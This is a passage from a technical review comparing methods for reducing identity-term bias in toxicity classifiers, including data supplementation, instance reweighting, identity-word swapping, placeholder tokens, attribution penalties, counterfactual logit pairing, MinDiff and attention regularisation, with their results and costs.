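The 50% was a share of the existing harmless examples, not a target toxic rate. In the Wikipedia data, which has 370 harmless comments containing "gay", the same rule would add 185 texts for that word, compared with 4,320 under the balancing formula. The rule also adds the fewest texts for words with few harmless examples, which need the most. The table applies the rule to three invented keywords with 1,000 tweets each and assumes that 18% of the added tweets are abusive, as in Twitter's supplement overall.

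| Toxic rate before | Added under the 50% rule | Toxic rate after | Harmless tweets needed to reach 9.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 53% | 5,540 |
| 30% | 350 | 27% | 2,270 |
| 15% | 425 | 16% | 640 |

The most imbalanced keyword gets the fewest tweets and remains mostly abusive, while the least imbalanced keyword's toxic rate rises slightly. In practice, the share of added tweets that are abusive would differ by keyword. It was probably high for "racist", since annotators had labelled 67% of the test tweets containing that word as abusive. Adding random tweets can move a keyword's toxic rate towards its natural level on the platform, but not reliably below it.

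The rule also made it hard to learn how much added data would have been enough. It increased the number of examples by a similar proportion for every keyword, so there was little variation to compare with the changes in BPSN AUC. Testing several proportions, such as 50%, 200% and 1,000%, would have shown whether larger supplements worked better.

Some keywords may also have needed little correction. Twitter sampled the test tweets in the same two ways as the original training data. Of the test tweets containing "gay", 17% were abusive, compared with 57.4% of the Wikipedia comments containing the word.

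#### No length matching

Yee and colleagues did not match the added tweets by length, although doing so had helped in the experiment on misogynous tweets. An imbalance among short tweets could therefore have remained, and length was not one of the properties they checked.

#### One day of tweets

All the added examples came from a single day. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) warns that a short sampling period can severely limit how well a system works on other data, especially if the period coincides with a particular event.

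February 1, 2022 was Chinese New Year and the start of Black History Month in the United States, so the model may have trained on many similar greetings and few ordinary uses of "Chinese" and "black". Three weeks later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the model could learn little from earlier examples about how people used "Russian" afterwards. That word appears in 7,082 of the test tweets, more than any other keyword except "fuckin".

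#### Small test sets and single runs

Some of the differences between keywords may be due to chance. The test data had 5,482 harmless tweets with "men" but only 141 with "lesbian", 101 with "Ethiopian" and 55 with "privileged". BPSN AUC was less certain for keywords with fewer test tweets, and the researchers recommended collecting more of them for rare keywords.

Variation between training runs may also add noise. Yee and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test tweets, which does not capture this variation. Retraining both models several times would show which keywords consistently improved or got worse.

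The researchers left the inconsistent results for future work. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* reports that Twitter laid off its entire machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. The layoffs made a follow-up inside the company less likely.

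## Reweighting existing comments instead of adding new ones

A developer can also correct the balance without collecting new texts, by giving some existing comments more weight in training and others less. Zhang and colleagues developed such a method for identity terms in 2020, partly because they considered adding new texts costly, and compared the two approaches.

### A biased dataset as a skewed sample

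Zhang and colleagues imagine an ideal distribution of comments in which toxicity is independent of identity terms. They treat the real dataset as a sample from that distribution, skewed because social prejudice makes hostile comments about some groups more likely to be included. Weighting the comments can correct the skew, much as pollsters give more weight to people from groups that rarely answer surveys.

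In their notation, X is the text of a comment, Y its label and Z the identity terms it contains. S equals 1 if the comment enters the dataset. Q stands for probabilities in the ideal distribution and P for probabilities in the dataset. The method rests on four assumptions:

1. P(·) = Q(· | S = 1). The dataset consists of the selected comments from the ideal distribution.
2. Q(Y | Z) = Q(Y). In the ideal distribution, the label is independent of the identity terms.
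3. Q(S = 1 | X, Y, Z) = Q(S = 1 | Y, Z) > 0. A comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and its terms, and is never zero.
4. P(Z) = Q(Z). Selection does not change how common each term is.

To make an average over the dataset equal an average over the ideal distribution, each comment needs the weight Q(x, y, z)/P(x, y, z). This ratio splits into three factors:

w = [Q(x | y, z)/P(x | y, z)] × [Q(y | z)/P(y | z)] × [Q(z)/P(z)].

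By assumptions 1 and 3, selection is random among comments with the same label and terms, so the first factor is 1. By assumption 4, the last factor is 1. Assumption 2 turns Q(y | z) into Q(y), which leaves

w = Q(y)/P(y | z).

A model that minimises the weighted loss on the biased dataset therefore minimises, on average, the ordinary loss on the ideal distribution.

Assumption 4 matters least because the identity terms are part of the text. Zhang and colleagues show that in this case, violating the assumption changes how much each text counts in training but not the correct prediction for it. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the same predictions whether or not the assumption holds.

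### The algorithm, and the weights for "gay"

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate P(y | z), the probability of each comment's label given its identity terms.
2. Divide Q(y) by this estimate to get the comment's weight.
3. Train and validate the classifier with each comment's loss multiplied by its weight.

For the first step, Zhang and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They split the data into parts and estimated the probabilities for each part with a model trained on the others, so that no comment's label affected its own weight. They set Q(y) equal to P(y), which keeps the overall toxic rate at 9.6% in the Wikipedia data. With this choice, every weight is 1 if the dataset has no bias.

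In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" are toxic. Ignoring length and other terms, each toxic comment gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17, and each non-toxic one gets 0.904/0.426, or about 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 non-toxic ones as 785. The weighted total is still 868, but the toxic share falls to 9.6%.

For the Wikipedia experiment, Z also included comment length, which serves the same purpose as length buckets. In the earlier invented example, 80% of short comments with "gay" were toxic, compared with 27% of long ones, so a short non-toxic comment of this kind would get a weight of 4.5 and a long one 1.2.

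### How weighting compares with supplementation

Both methods bring "gay" to the same toxic rate, but they leave the model with different material.

| Comments containing "gay" | Original | Supplemented | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, as counted in the loss | 498 | 498 | 83 |
| Harmless comments, as counted in the loss | 370 | 4,690 | 785 |
| Toxic rate | 57.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Share of all training data | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
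| Different harmless texts | 370 | 4,690 | 370 |

A harmless comment with "gay" gets about 12.7 times the weight of a toxic one, the same factor by which the word raises the odds of toxicity in the original data. A developer could reach the same balance by copying each of the 370 harmless comments about twelve more times. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) treat resampling and reweighting as one operation in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Their formula, P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z), equals the weight above when Q(y) = P(y).

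Supplementation replaces the copies with new texts, so it should do better than reweighting when a term has very few harmless examples. Suppose a term appears in 20 toxic comments and 2 harmless ones. Each harmless comment gets a weight of 9.9, so the two make up 90% of the term's total weight, and a network can memorise them. If there are no harmless comments, reweighting can only make the toxic ones count less.

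Weighting also magnifies labelling errors. If 5% of the 370 harmless labels were wrong, those 18 or 19 comments would count as about 39, almost half as much as all the comments labelled toxic.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that a network with far more parameters than it needs is likely to reach the same solution with or without weights. Such a network can fit every training comment almost perfectly, and a loss near zero stays near zero whatever its weight. Developers can counter this with regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the data. Adding new texts is less vulnerable to this problem because it gives the network more data to fit.

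Weighting should do better than adding new comments when the dataset already has plenty of varied harmless examples. People have labelled these examples, and they come from the right kind of discussion, so they don't have an encyclopedic style that the model could use to separate them from toxic comments. Weighting also works in the other direction, since the formula raises the weight of toxic comments with terms like "straight" if the data has too few of them.

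### The two head-to-head tests

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, Jigsaw's collection of forum comments. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data and model | AUC, original test set | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, baseline | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Wikipedia, supplemented | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
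| Wikipedia, weighted | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Civil Comments, baseline | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| Civil Comments, supplemented | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Civil Comments, weighted | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

On Wikipedia, weighting lowered FPED by 35% and FNED by 32%, compared with 29% and 16% for supplementation. The researchers trained only the weighted model and copied the other two models' results from the 2018 paper, so they ran no significance test. Weighting's FPED was 0.50 lower than supplementation's, but in the 2018 experiment the random control, which should not have affected the bias, differed from the baseline by 0.36. The results support the claim that weighting is about as good as supplementation, but provide little evidence that it is better.

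For Civil Comments, the team trained all three models itself, using a small recurrent network, and tested the differences for significance. The supplemented model was trained on 15,249 extra texts from the Wikipedia data. Both methods removed almost all of the FPED, and the difference between them was tiny and not significant. The average gap per term was about 0.4 percentage points with supplementation and 0.2 with weighting. Neither method lowered FNED significantly.

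The bias in this test was probably concentrated in a few terms. The baseline flagged only 3.5% of the harmless template sentences but had an FPED of 3.088, roughly what would result if it flagged 30% of the sentences for six of the 50 terms and none for the rest. The published chart shows "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" among the affected terms. With weighting, the overall false positive rate fell to 0.1%, and a rate that low is enough to keep FPED close to zero.

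Weighting lowered AUC on the original test set from 0.928 to 0.922, a significant drop, while supplementation left it unchanged. A small loss is expected because the test comments share the training data's imbalance, which the weighted model no longer uses. In a third test, on sexist tweets, weighting lowered the corresponding AUC from 0.920 to 0.897, while the rival method of adding copies of tweets with the genders swapped lowered it to 0.911.

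One likely reason supplementation did not lower AUC on Civil Comments is that 15,249 texts were far too few to balance the data. Based on the paper's term frequencies, matching the overall toxic rate of 8% would have taken about 13,600 more harmless comments with "gay" and about 56,000 more with "white". Most of the link between terms and toxicity must have stayed in the data, where the model could still use it on ordinary comments. The test therefore compares a nearly complete correction by reweighting with a partial one by supplementation, and the difference in AUC may have more to do with the amount of correction than with the method. The result also suggests that a model can score well on the templates without balanced training data.

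Weighting did not fully balance the data. Before weighting, "gay" appeared in 1.29% of toxic comments and 0.35% of all comments; afterward, it appeared in 0.39% and 0.34%. The share of toxic comments containing "white" fell from 5.98% to 2.89%, still above the 2.14% for all comments. The figures for "old" and "American" hardly changed, probably because Zhang and colleagues computed the weights from the dataset's identity labels instead of from words, and a word like "old" need not match any label.

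### Should labels be independent of identity terms?

Assumption 2 does not hold in real discussions, because people attack some groups more than others. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from Civil Comments that imply that 9% of comments mentioning Christians are toxic, compared with 22% for Muslims, 27% for LGBTQ people and 31% for Black people.

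Zhang and colleagues' ideal distribution represents a world without prejudice, so their assumption is a choice about how a classifier ought to behave. The choice is defensible, since what others write about gay people should not raise the toxicity score of a person's comment about being gay. But moderators deal with real comments, and the choice can make a classifier miss more of the abuse in them.

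*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm in simulations motivated by medicine. The simulations used an older weighting formula by Kamiran and Calders, which matches the one above when Q(y) = P(y). In one scenario, a minority making up 20% of the population truly had a higher rate of a condition, 13.5% compared with 10%. Weighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap in missed cases between the two groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from this increase. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

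For a simple logistic regression, Ionescu and colleagues show that weighting shifts the log-odds of every prediction for a group by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group),

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]. For "gay" in the Wikipedia data, the shift divides the odds of toxicity by 12.7. A comment that previously scored 0.9 would now score 0.41 and pass a threshold of 0.5. Only comments that had scored above 0.93 would still be flagged. A neural network that reads the whole comment need not behave so uniformly, and in the Civil Comments test the weighted model actually missed slightly fewer toxic template sentences, 6.1% compared with 6.8%. Those sentences are blunt, however, and the danger is greatest for abuse that a model already finds hard to recognise.

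Template tests also hide a conflict between definitions of fairness. Zhang and colleagues prove that if labels are independent of identity terms in the test data, a model with equal error rates for all groups also flags the same share of each group's comments, and the same share of its flags are correct for each group. On real comments, toxicity rates can differ between groups, and then equal error rates don't guarantee the other two properties. For example, if a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments and misses 20% of toxic ones in every group, and 27% of the comments about one group are toxic but only 9% of those about another, it flags 25% of the first group's comments and 12% of the second's. About 86% of its flags are correct for the first group and 61% for the second.

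The loss of accuracy fits a broader result from Schrouff and colleagues, who distinguish tasks in which the label produces the text or image from tasks in which the text produces the label. Toxicity seems to be the second kind, because raters read a comment and then judge it. They show that in such tasks, balancing can keep a model's performance stable when the unwanted link changes, but may not produce the best available model. They tested this on ratings of whether product reviews were helpful, with artificial word endings linked to the rating. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 9% to 40% on data without the link. But when each model was tested on data like its own training data, accuracy was 57% with balancing and 66% when only the ratings were balanced.

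Reweighting also relies on the labels being correct. If raters too often label harmless mentions of a group as toxic, giving toxic comments less weight may partly compensate, but it reduces the weight of real abuse as well as that of the mislabelled comments. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) instead combines many biased labels with a small set of better ones. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the better ones gave the highest AUC, but no strategy was best on every measure of fairness.

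### Group rebalancing on Civil Comments in 2025 and 2026

Much current research uses a benchmark version of Civil Comments with 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. Its main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. The table gives this figure in percent, as reported by Qiao et al. and Jo et al.

| Training method | Qiao and colleagues, 2025 | Jo and colleagues, 2026 |
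|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| Sampling every group equally often | 72.0 | – |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| A learned weight for each comment | 71.7 | – |
| LEIA, which adjusts outputs where errors concentrate | – | 72.9 |

Simple rebalancing comes within about a point of the best result, but it lowers average accuracy, as weighting did in 2020. In the 2026 comparison, Group DRO had an average accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 92.1% for plain training.

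However, the benchmark provides little information about false positives. Sampling all groups equally pushes the toxic rate for each identity towards 50%, whereas the formula Q(y)/P(y | z) pushes it towards the overall rate. Jo and colleagues argue that the main imbalance in the benchmark is a general shortage of toxic comments. If so, the worst group under plain training is probably a toxic one, and much of the improvement comes from catching more abuse. A model can catch more abuse while also flagging more harmless comments, as happened when Reichert and colleagues trained on data that was half toxic.

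Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured the two kinds of error separately. Surana trained a small version of BERT on 160,000 of the comments, giving each combination of identity and label roughly the same total weight. BPSN AUC improved for all eight identities tested, for example from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay and lesbian people. But BNSP AUC fell for every identity with enough data to measure it, for example from 0.95 to 0.83 for white people, and overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926. AUC within each group stayed about the same. The weights mostly lowered the scores of comments about these groups relative to other comments, without making the model better at telling insults from neutral mentions.

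The average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A website that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would have deleted more of them after the correction. The test had only 276 comments mentioning white people and 129 mentioning gay and lesbian people, so the figures are uncertain.

The method of balancing also matters. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments could drop sharply during training when they gave small groups more weight or sampled them more often. Discarding comments until the groups were equal in size avoided the drop. Developers can also train the network normally and then retrain only its last layer on a small balanced set, which reached 70.1% in the comparison by Qiao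 and colleagues. Wrong labels can also reduce accuracy. When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the training labels, Group DRO fell from 69.0% to 57.6%, slightly below plain training on the original labels.

Newer networks are still biased. *UNMASK* (2026) identified ten misleading patterns in Civil Comments, six of which contain identity words, and found that BERT and its successor RoBERTa relied on all ten in every training run. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that classifiers' false positive rates on this data are up to 3.6 times as high for comments that mention an identity group. None of these newer studies tested both added texts and weights, so the 2020 comparison is still the most direct evidence on how the two methods differ, despite its small networks and incomplete supplement.

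## What each mitigation method costs

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding non-toxic examples brings "a high cost for extra data collection and annotation", because developers must select each new sentence by identity term, label and length. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), Liu and Avci also call extra data costly in many cases. Attanasio and colleagues object that developers have to filter a large source such as Wikipedia and then retrain on a much larger dataset.

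The original experiment took less work than these descriptions suggest. Dixon and colleagues selected article snippets by term and length, which a short program can do, and labelled 1,000 texts only to check that the articles were as harmless as they assumed. Zhang's team needed even less labelling for its own test on Civil Comments, because the 15,249 comments it added came from the Wikipedia data and already had labels.

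Twitter's approach was much more expensive. If Yee and colleagues had five annotators review each of the roughly 46,000 added tweets, as was usual at Twitter, the labelling took about 230,000 judgements.

| Added texts | Number | Human judgements | Growth of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article snippets | 4,620 | at least 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Wikipedia comments, added to Civil Comments | 15,249 | no new ones | about 1% |
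| Tweets | about 46,000 | about 230,000 (estimate) | 9% |

Twitter needed about 230,000 judgements to get 36,039 non-abusive examples this way, or about six per example. For Wikipedia, one check for every five snippets was enough. But Twitter already labelled tweets regularly, and its original training set had taken about 2.6 million judgements, with five annotators per tweet. An extra 9% is a modest expense for such a company, but a small website could hardly afford that many judgements.

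The computing required was small in every case. Twitter's model took less than six hours to train on two graphics processors, so 9% more tweets would add about half an hour. The team also reused its existing training settings instead of searching for new ones.

Language models can probably make most of these judgements far more cheaply now. If a developer used GPT-5-mini to screen a set of comments that was 90% harmless, about three quarters of the comments would pass at the error rates Becker and colleagues found. About 1% of those that passed would be toxic, close to the 0.5% for Wikipedia articles. The labels would be good enough, but the filter could still discard some of the most useful harmless comments.

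### Swapping identity words

A developer can also edit existing texts instead of looking for new ones. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* applies this to a dataset of tweets labeled as sexist or harmless. A program replaces each gendered word in a training tweet with its counterpart, such as "he" with "she", and adds the edited copy under the original label. Words for men then appear as often as words for women in both sexist and harmless tweets, so a word's gender no longer helps predict the label.

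*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* reports that swapping cut FPED from 0.254 to 0.040 and FNED from 0.301 to 0.044 in one type of recurrent network. AUC on ordinary tweets fell slightly, from 0.887 to 0.879. Also using word embeddings with gender stereotypes removed lowered FPED further, to 0.027, although these embeddings did not reduce it without swapping. AUC on the templates rose only from 0.633 to 0.657, so the network still often ranked harmless sentences above abusive ones, even though its error rates were similar across genders.

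Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,723 swapped tweets, which enlarged the data by about a quarter. FPED fell from 0.147 to 0.047 and FNED from 0.204 to 0.050, both slightly better than with their own weighting method.

Swapping needs a list of word pairs, though a developer can reuse a published one. It also produces nonsense such as "He gives birth", but a few odd sentences may do little harm. Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If a tweet repeats a stereotype about women, the swapped version keeps the label "sexist" even though it may now make a claim about men that no rater would call sexist.

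The method also becomes unwieldy with many groups. Each tweet needs only one copy when there are two genders, but a comment containing one of 50 identity terms has 49 possible copies, one for each of the other terms. The 868 Wikipedia comments that contain "gay" would by themselves produce more than 42,000 copies.

Choosing substitutes at random keeps the number of added examples down, but may not work as well. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, added copies of Wikipedia comments with their identity terms swapped for others. They measured the average change in a classifier's score when one identity term replaced another. On short harmless comments from another forum, the average change fell only from 0.140 to 0.127. On harmless template sentences it rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

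### Replacing every identity term with one token

Another method hides the identity terms from the classifier. A program replaces "gay", "Muslim" and all other listed terms with the same placeholder, both in the training data and in every comment the trained classifier scores. Template sentences that differ only in their identity term become identical, so the classifier gives them the same score. In Liu and Avci's test, FPED fell from 2.77 to 0 and FNED from 3.51 to 0.

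Harmless mentions can still be misclassified when the gap is zero, because the placeholder appears in every comment that contained one of the terms it replaces. In Zhang's counts, about 30% of the comments containing "gay", "homosexual", "Mexican", "blind" or "black" are toxic, three times the overall rate. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a mention of any group as a sign of toxicity.

In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, the original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. When a placeholder replaced the identity terms, both scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would treat the two groups equally by flagging both sentences.

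The reported loss of accuracy varies widely. Liu and Avci found that replacing identity terms lowered F1 on the Wikipedia test comments from 0.728 to 0.607 and AUC from 0.948 to 0.904. They suggest that the classifier lost useful information along with the terms.

Their error rates suggest another cause as well. Wrongly flagged comments rose from 1.0% to 1.4% of the whole test set, but fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the comments with identity terms. The extra false positives must have come from comments without any listed term, which the replacement left unchanged. Other researchers found much smaller losses. In Garg's experiment, AUC on the test comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 with every method. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, by Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn (2022), reports a fall from 0.959 to 0.956. The drop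 in F1 to 0.607 may be partly due to one training setup.

Replacement also does nothing for terms missing from the list, and it cannot hide a group that the rest of the sentence reveals. Garg and colleagues give the examples "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which still differ after replacement because "church" and "temple" remain.

### Penalising attribution to identity terms

Liu and Avci's own method leaves the words in place but discourages the classifier from relying on them. It needs a measure of how much each word contributes to a score, and they used integrated gradients. This technique starts from an uninformative input, moves in small steps towards the real comment, and adds up the effect of each word on the score along the way. For input feature i, with real value xᵢ and uninformative value x′ᵢ, the contribution is

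aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where f is the classifier's score. Each word consists of many such features, and its attribution is their sum. The training loss then becomes

cross-entropy + λ × (sum of squared attributions of the identity terms).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier gives "I am gay" a high score because of the word "gay", the penalty is large, and training pushes the classifier to rely on other evidence.

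The results were strong on almost every measure. FPED fell from 2.77 to 0.01 and FNED from 3.51 to 0.11, while F1 on ordinary comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752. The score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the new score of 0.144 for "I am straight". Simply giving comments with identity terms ten times the weight, whatever their label, did not help, and FPED rose to 2.90. (Zhang's weights also depend on the label.)

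The main drawback is computing time. The integral has no simple solution, so Liu and Avci approximated it at 50 points, each requiring another gradient calculation. Training took 30 minutes instead of 1. With 10 points it took 6 minutes, but they do not report how well that version performed. If the same ratios held for Twitter's model, a six-hour training run would take a day and a half with 10 points or more than a week with 50.

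Finding a good value for λ takes further runs. Liu and Avci tried nine values, the powers of ten from 1 to 100 million, which would take four and a half hours at 30 minutes each. They also found a method that takes less compute if the classifier is already trained. Two more passes through the data with the penalty brought FPED to zero, although F1 on comments with identity terms fell from 0.692 to 0.660.

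The method still needs a list of identity terms, and it can make the classifier miss abuse that depends on them. In "That's so gay", the identity term is itself the insult, so a classifier that ignores the term can't detect the abuse. Liu and Avci acknowledge this problem, but it has little effect on their averages. Missed toxic comments rose only from 5.7% to 5.8% of all comments with identity terms.

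### Counterfactual logit pairing

Counterfactual logit pairing, the method that Garg and colleagues favoured, penalises differences between scores directly. During training, a program makes a copy of each comment that contains an identity term and substitutes another term at random. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where x is the comment, x′ is the copy and g is the classifier's output before its conversion into a score between 0 and 1. Unlike swapping, the method does not give the copy a label of its own. It asks only that the classifier respond to both versions in the same way.

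With λ set to 5, the average score change on short harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14, so the classifier flagged neither, whereas the placeholder version would have flagged both.

The classifier also missed more abuse. Among toxic test comments with identity terms, it missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 depended on the particular group named, as "That's so gay" does. Garg and colleagues call such a comment and its copy with a different group swapped in an asymmetric pair, because the two should not get the same score. The classifier may have missed the other 56 because scores for comments with identity terms fell in general while the threshold stayed at 0.5. If so, a lower threshold would catch some of them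 but also produce more false positives.

The researchers tried to protect asymmetric cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. This made little difference because the classifier had learned nearly identical internal representations for identity terms such as "gay" and "straight", so it treated them similarly in insults too.

A much weaker penalty avoided most of these drawbacks. With λ at 0.05, the average score change on harmless comments halved to 0.071. The share of harmless comments passed differed between identity terms by an average of 0.058, down from 0.084, and the share of toxic comments caught differed by 0.078, down slightly from 0.082. With λ at 5, the gap for harmless comments shrank further, to 0.041, but the gap for toxic comments grew to 0.112. Developers therefore have to consider both kinds of error when choosing λ, and AUC doesn't help with the choice because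 it hardly changed.

Overall accuracy can hide a drop in the detection of toxic comments. In LinkedIn's experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues used pairing with both substituted terms and placeholders. Their strongest version correctly classified 73.3% of toxic comments, down from 82.7%, and 94.6% of harmless comments, up from 92.6%. It missed over 50% more toxic comments, but overall accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.5% because most comments are harmless. AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.949, so a new threshold would probably not fully reverse the loss.

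Pairing also needs a list of terms, and it helps only a little with terms that aren't on the list. Garg's team trained with 35 terms and tested on 12 held-out terms, for which the average score change fell from 0.091 to 0.076 at best. Wadhwa and colleagues tried to make longer lists with less work by taking ten known pairs and searching for words used in similar contexts. Their examples of possible pairs include "boy–girl" but also "guy–wife" and "boy–person", so someone still has to check the results.

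### MinDiff

MinDiff, a technique from Google, compares groups of real texts without editing them. It adds a penalty when harmless texts about different groups get different distributions of scores (Prost and Beutel, 2020, *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*). If the distributions match, the groups have the same false positive rate at any threshold.

An early version matched only the averages and variances of the scores, which left room for one group to have more scores above the threshold. The later version uses maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

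E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are the scores of random texts about one group, b and b′ are those of texts about another, and E is an average. The function k measures how close two scores are. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses exp(−(s − t)²/0.01) for scores s and t, which equals 1 for identical scores and 0.37 for scores 0.1 apart. If all texts about one group score 0.1 and all texts about the other score 0.2, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37, or 1.26. It gives zero when the two distributions are the same.

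*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019) reports that this version lost less accuracy for a given gain in fairness than the alternatives it tested. Google had earlier tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from what the classifier has learned. It too often ruined the classifier during training, and product teams became wary of it. Prost and Beutel write that Google used MinDiff to improve several of its content moderation classifiers, but give no error rates.

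MinDiff needs examples whose group is known. Prost and Beutel designed it to work with a small sample, so a developer may not need the thousands of comments it takes to balance a dataset. But according to TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, part of the guide to Google's machine-learning software, the developer still needs enough labelled examples from the group on which the classifier performs poorly. The Wikipedia data has 370 harmless comments with "gay", which may be enough, but fewer than 40 with "bisexual", so for that term the developer would probably have to collect the same kind of text that supplementation adds.

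Training can also slow down when there are many groups. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) tested a real policy-enforcement system made up of several classifiers. Standard MinDiff was too slow to run at that scale, so the researchers developed a faster variant.

Developers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, and results from similar methods suggest this is hard. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of training-time fairness methods, tested three of them on Jigsaw's comments. Increasing fairness usually reduced accuracy. Fairness scores also varied more between runs than accuracy did, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a given setting works.

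### Attention regularisation without a term list

The attention measure that Attanasio and colleagues used to search for biased terms is also the basis of EAR, their training method that needs no list. It applies to networks such as BERT, which build up the meaning of each word by taking in information from the others. The measure is an entropy, which for word i, ignoring a smoothing step, is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ,

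where aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that the network gives to word j when it processes word i. In a five-word sentence, the entropy is zero if the network looks only at the word itself, and log 5, or about 1.6, if it looks at all five equally. EAR rewards higher entropy in every layer, so the network has to read each word in more of its context.

On templates about women, EAR reached an average subgroup AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for plain BERT and 0.78 for the list-based method. F1 on ordinary tweets also rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.9%.

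The gain does not seem to have come from fewer false positives. Judging by the published F1 scores, plain BERT and EAR both flagged roughly 57% of the harmless template sentences, but EAR caught about 86% of the misogynous ones, compared with BERT's 75%. In a second test, on a hate speech dataset with Dixon's 50 identity terms, the same calculation suggests that BERT flagged about a quarter of the harmless sentences and EAR more than nine in ten, even though EAR improved subgroup AUC from 0.69 to 0.74. These are rough estimates from averages over ten runs. Since 88% of the second test's training set was hateful, a higher threshold might correct much of the problem, but a developer who used EAR at the default threshold could get far more false positives.

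Attanasio and colleagues needed 22 hours on one graphics processor to train and test EAR ten times, compared with 7 hours for plain BERT and 72 for the competing method. They say the attention calculation itself adds little time. EAR probably took longer than plain BERT mostly because it always ran for 20 passes through the data, while plain BERT could stop early.

The Italian test of EAR is a rare comparison with supplementation. A Jigsaw classifier trained with added Wikipedia articles reached an F1 of 47% on Italian templates, compared with 41% for EAR. On real tweets, EAR reached 83% and the Jigsaw classifier 80%. But the two classifiers started from different pretrained models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of either method.

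### Comparing the costs

The methods also differ in how much of the training process a developer has to control. Supplementation and swapping change only the training data, so they work even if the developer can only upload a file of examples. Weighting requires software that accepts a weight for each example. The penalties require changes to the training loss, so TensorFlow classifies both MinDiff and logit pairing as training-time techniques.

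None of this is possible with a closed model that the developer cannot retrain. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* instead applies fairness algorithms, including MinDiff, to the outputs of closed language models.

| Method | New text | New labels | Term list | Extra training time | Access needed | Change in accuracy on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementation from Wikipedia | 4,620 snippets | 1,000 as a check | Yes | About 4% | Training data | AUC −0.001 |
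| Supplementation from Twitter | About 46,000 tweets | About 230,000 judgements (estimate) | Yes | About 9% | Training data | AUC −0.002 |
| Instance weighting | None | None | Yes, or group labels | Little | Example weights | AUC −0.004 to −0.023 |
| Gender swapping | Edited copies | None | Word pairs | About 25% in one test | Training data | AUC −0.008 to −0.011 |
| One token for all terms | None | None | Yes | Little | Training data and incoming texts | AUC −0.003 to −0.044 |
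| Attribution penalty | None | None | Yes | 6 to 30 times as long | Training loss | AUC +0.012 |
| Logit pairing | Temporary copies | None | Yes | Not reported | Training loss | AUC about 0 to −0.010 |
| MinDiff | Only if a group has too few examples | Group labels for a sample | Yes, or group labels | Can be too slow with many groups | Training loss | Not reported for toxic comments |
| Attention regularisation | None | None | No | About 3 times as long | Training loss and attention weights | F1 up 1 to 2 points on misogyny |

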